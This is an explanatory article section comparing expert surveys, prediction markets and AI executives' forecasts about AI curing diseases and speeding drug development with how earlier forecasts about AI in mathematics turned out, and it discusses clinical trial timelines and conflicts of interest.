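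## What do forecasters and scientists expect, and how have earlier forecasts done?

The typical expert expects AI to change medicine much more slowly than the heads of AI companies do. Both views are estimates, because nobody can calculate when regulators will trust an early sign of benefit in Alzheimer's disease or how many experiments better reasoning will make unnecessary. Earlier forecasts about AI have been badly wrong, usually too cautious about mathematics and too hopeful about drugs.

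### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts on AI. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers that 277 of them gave between August 18 and September 15, 2025. They were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The institute also surveyed 58 superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests, and 1,022 members of the public.

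For one question, experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast what percentage of sales of recently approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs, or products derived from them. The experts' median forecast was 1.6 percent for 2027, 5 percent for 2030 and 25 percent for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts expected less than 10 percent, and another quarter expected more than half. The superforecasters' median for 2040 was 45 percent, and the public's was 15 percent.

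These numbers depend heavily on what counts as "AI-discovered". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) will count a drug if its company reports at least one significant use of AI in discovering it. Several experts gave high answers because nearly every company may use AI somewhere in its research by 2040. The share could then approach 100 percent even if drugs took just as long to develop and worked no better. So the superforecasters may expect more companies to use AI without expecting more cures.

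The question also concerns AI methods that became available after 2022. A strict reading excludes the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which dates from 2020, and probably rentosertib. If a company began looking for a drug in 2023 and spent 18 months on early research and the usual 8.3 years on trials, the drug would arrive in late 2032. On that reading, even 5 percent by 2030 looks high.

The panel has no separate group for biologists or drug developers. Its members know a lot about AI and the economy, but many probably know no more about clinical trials than other well-informed people.

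### Forecasts about health

In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast health outcomes under slow and under rapid AI progress by 2030. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects them to kill 1.65 million in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

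Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would reduce these deaths much in the near term. They blamed the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Doctors can already treat all three diseases, but many of the people who die of them never get the drugs. Some panelists thought AI might save more lives by making poor countries richer.

The median expert also expects American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 85 in 2100 if AI progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. The extra ten years from rapid progress would be a large gain, but Amodei's 2024 essay suggested that AI might help people live to 150, long before 2100.

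RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* asked a separate group of forecasters whether, by the end of 2035, the FDA would accept an application to start human trials of a new drug based only on computer simulations, with no evidence from cells or animals. They put the chance at 9 percent.

Nobody seems to have published a new expert survey on drugs or disease since the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Predictions with specific dates since then have come mostly from executives, most of whom have money at stake.

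### Predictions from people with something to sell

Demis Hassabis said on American television in April 2025 that AI might end disease, perhaps within "the next decade or so". He runs Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, so he has a stake in AI drug design.

Dario Amodei has been less consistent. On August 15, 2026, he wrote that AI companies, including his own, Anthropic, had not yet kept their big promises to benefit the world. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the claim that AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", and that most people thought it deceptive. He wrote that "actually curing cancer" would persuade people. At the time, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its backers expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

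Less than three months later, Amodei made a similar claim himself. In a video for investors on November 10, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders were more careful in their letter to investors, writing that AI could bring cures for major diseases "within reach".

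If trials keep taking about eight years, any drug approved by November 2036 has to enter trials by about the middle of 2028. Companies would have less than two years to find cures for four groups of diseases, and cancer alone is more than a hundred diseases. For Amodei's prediction to come true, trials would have to be much shorter and the science much better. A disease can also remain common after a cure is approved. Pills that cure more than 95 percent of hepatitis C patients have existed since about 2014, but the World Health Organization estimated that 50 million people still had the disease in 2022.

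Karl Lauterbach, a doctor and former German health minister, called Amodei's timeline impossible. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back on Dario Amodei* (Marcus, 2026) reports that Eli Lilly's chief executive also objected. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, had just explained why he wouldn't buy Anthropic's shares. Drug executives aren't neutral either, because Anthropic now plans to develop its own drugs.

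Eric Topol, a cardiologist who studies AI in medicine, is harder to dismiss as hostile to AI because much of his own work depends on its success. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes him as a "superfan" of Hassabis, who endorsed one of Topol's books. Amprazis (2026), in *Τελικά η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη θα θεραπεύσει τον καρκίνο;*, summarizes Topol's argument that medicine still can't cure diseases simpler than cancer, such as diabetes and Alzheimer's. Amprazis adds that AlphaFold has not led to a single cure. However, Alzheimer's is not a simple disease, and a drug based on AlphaFold would normally still be in trials.

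### Narasimhan's eight years

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis, makes the most useful of these predictions because he gives numbers. He has interests on both sides. He joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, and Novartis works with Isomorphic, but he runs a company that AI firms hope to compete with.

In an interview with the Financial Times in November, Novartis CEO Narasimhan rejected the idea that AI would cure cancer in five to ten years. *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期* (赵, 2026) reports that he expects AI to cut the average time to develop a drug from 12 years to eight within a decade. He also hopes that 12 percent of the drugs that enter human trials will eventually succeed, up from 8 percent. Companies would then need to test about eight candidates for each approved drug, instead of 12 or 13.

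Even this forecast could be hard to check. If he means that drugs approved in 2036 will have taken eight years on average, work on them has to begin around 2028, so companies would have to reach the faster pace almost at once. If he means that projects starting in 2036 will take eight years, nobody will know whether he was right until 2044.

Narasimhan is cautious because, by his company's estimate, scientists understand only about 5 percent of what happens in the human body. That figure is a guess, since nobody knows how much there is to understand. He said scientists understand code and language far better, so AI models learn and predict much more successfully in those areas. He still expects animal and human trials to be necessary, though he thinks regulators might ease their requirements if companies could show that they reliably predict how a drug will behave in people. He expects AI's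 real effect to fall somewhere between what AI companies hope for and what skeptics in his own industry expect.

### Mathematics came sooner than expected

Forecasts about mathematics are now old enough to check. In the same 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus answered a stricter question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), which required an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The institute also ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 that covered the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

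| Event | Forecast | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts (2022) | July 2025 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027 | 10% from the median expert (2025) | September 2026 |
| AI solves one alone, and a journal publishes the proof | Median date December 2035 (June 2026) | Proof in September 2026 |

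An event with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise is weak evidence that a forecast was wrong. At the experts' estimates of 8.6 and 10 percent, the chance of both events happening would be less than 1 percent if they were independent. The actual chance would be higher, because faster progress in AI makes both more likely. This shared cause is also where the experts probably went wrong, by underestimating how quickly the models would improve.

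The experts also disagreed with each other. A quarter gave at least a 50 percent chance of a solution by 2030, while another quarter gave 10 percent or less. Those who gave low odds often argued that these problems needed deep new concepts, or that AI would need an entirely new design. Others pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of anyone solving another by the end of 2027 was about 9 percent, so the median expert's 10 percent added almost nothing for AI.

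Some panelists had a better reason for their low numbers. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which they thought made an early date nearly impossible. Slow journals may also partly explain why the date on Metaculus was so late, but not why it moved later. In January 2025, the median date was December 2033. By June 2026, less than three months before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the median date was two years later than that. Only 17 people had answered by then, so a few newcomers could have shifted it.

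The 230 people who had made forecasts for *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) by November 2025 together put the chance at 38 percent.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was an even bigger surprise, though nobody seems to have surveyed experts about it in the same way. After the Navier–Stokes proof, mathematicians generally thought Riemann would be far harder. Neuroskeptic writes that, just weeks before the Riemann proof appeared, experts were saying AI might be ready for the problem by 2050. That estimate was informal, but it was more than two decades too late.

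### Drugs came later than promised

In January 2025, Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem and might finish in a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved it first, in 20 months, so his timing was nearly right. That month he also said he expected an AI-designed drug from Isomorphic to be in trials by the end of the year. Isomorphic later moved the target to the end of 2026, and by November it was no longer giving a date.

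Recursion, founded in 2013, once aimed to find treatments for 100 diseases by 2025. In May of that year it shelved three drug candidates to save money, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025), and none of the drugs it had discovered with AI had reached the market.

Investors' expectations have swung widely. Venture capitalists put about $1.8 billion into AI drug companies in 2021, the peak year, but only about half as much in 2025 by September. The $5 billion that Isomorphic raised in 2026 is nearly three times the 2021 total. No AI-designed drug won FDA approval in between, so investors were probably responding to the models' progress instead.

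Amateur forecasters were also too hopeful. On Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, traders in *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* put the chance at 30 percent in January 2025. By December they had lowered it to 9 percent, and no such drug won approval.

The January figure was too high even at the time. A company would have had to apply to the FDA by early 2025 to get through review in time, and none of the best-known candidates had finished its Phase III trials. Traders on another Manifold market put the chance that the FDA would approve an AI-developed cure for a previously incurable major illness before 2030 at 53 percent. That looks even less realistic, since rentosertib, one of the most advanced candidates, is unlikely to be approved before late 2029 and isn't expected to be a cure.

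But the two records aren't fully comparable. The forecasts that underestimated the pace of progress in mathematics came mostly from independent experts, while those that overestimated it in drugs came from companies with a financial interest and a few dozen people betting play money. The panel's estimate of 1.6 percent for 2027 will be one of the first forecasts about AI drugs from independent experts that can be checked against results.

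### Is the next surprise more likely?

The best reason to expect surprises outside mathematics is that forecasters were wrong about the models, and the same models are now being used in biology. People who say AI cannot produce the new ideas needed to tackle disease should be less confident than they were a year ago, because critics wrongly said the same about a Millennium problem. It is also harder to dismiss a prediction just because it comes from the head of an AI company, since Hassabis was closer on the Millennium problems than most of the independent experts.

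Lab leaders have been wrong too. Murphy and colleagues quote a panelist who called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code "a fantastic dud". That was in 2025, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei seems to have been too early rather than completely wrong. Being a few years too early would matter a lot for a promise about cancer with a ten-year deadline.

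The main argument against expecting the same surprise in medicine is that skeptics about drugs mostly base their low forecasts on how long trials take, whereas skeptics about mathematics doubted what AI could do. A more capable model may not shorten the trials.

Failure is also much more serious in medicine than in mathematics. A failed drug trial costs millions of dollars and puts patients at risk, while a failed strategy on the way to the Riemann proof used only computing time.

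Pressure from drug companies could speed up approvals without improving medicine. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) warns that companies will probably push for shorter or smaller trials as AI produces more drug candidates. If regulators gave in, forecasts of early approval could come true while patients took drugs backed by less evidence.

The surprise in mathematics is a good reason to expect AI to find drug targets and molecules sooner than most people think, but a much weaker reason to expect faster trials. Narasimhan says that early discovery takes about four of the 12 years needed to develop a drug, and that AI can already save up to two of them. Even if AI cut discovery time to nothing, a new drug would still take about eight years if trials stayed the same, which is what he already predicts.
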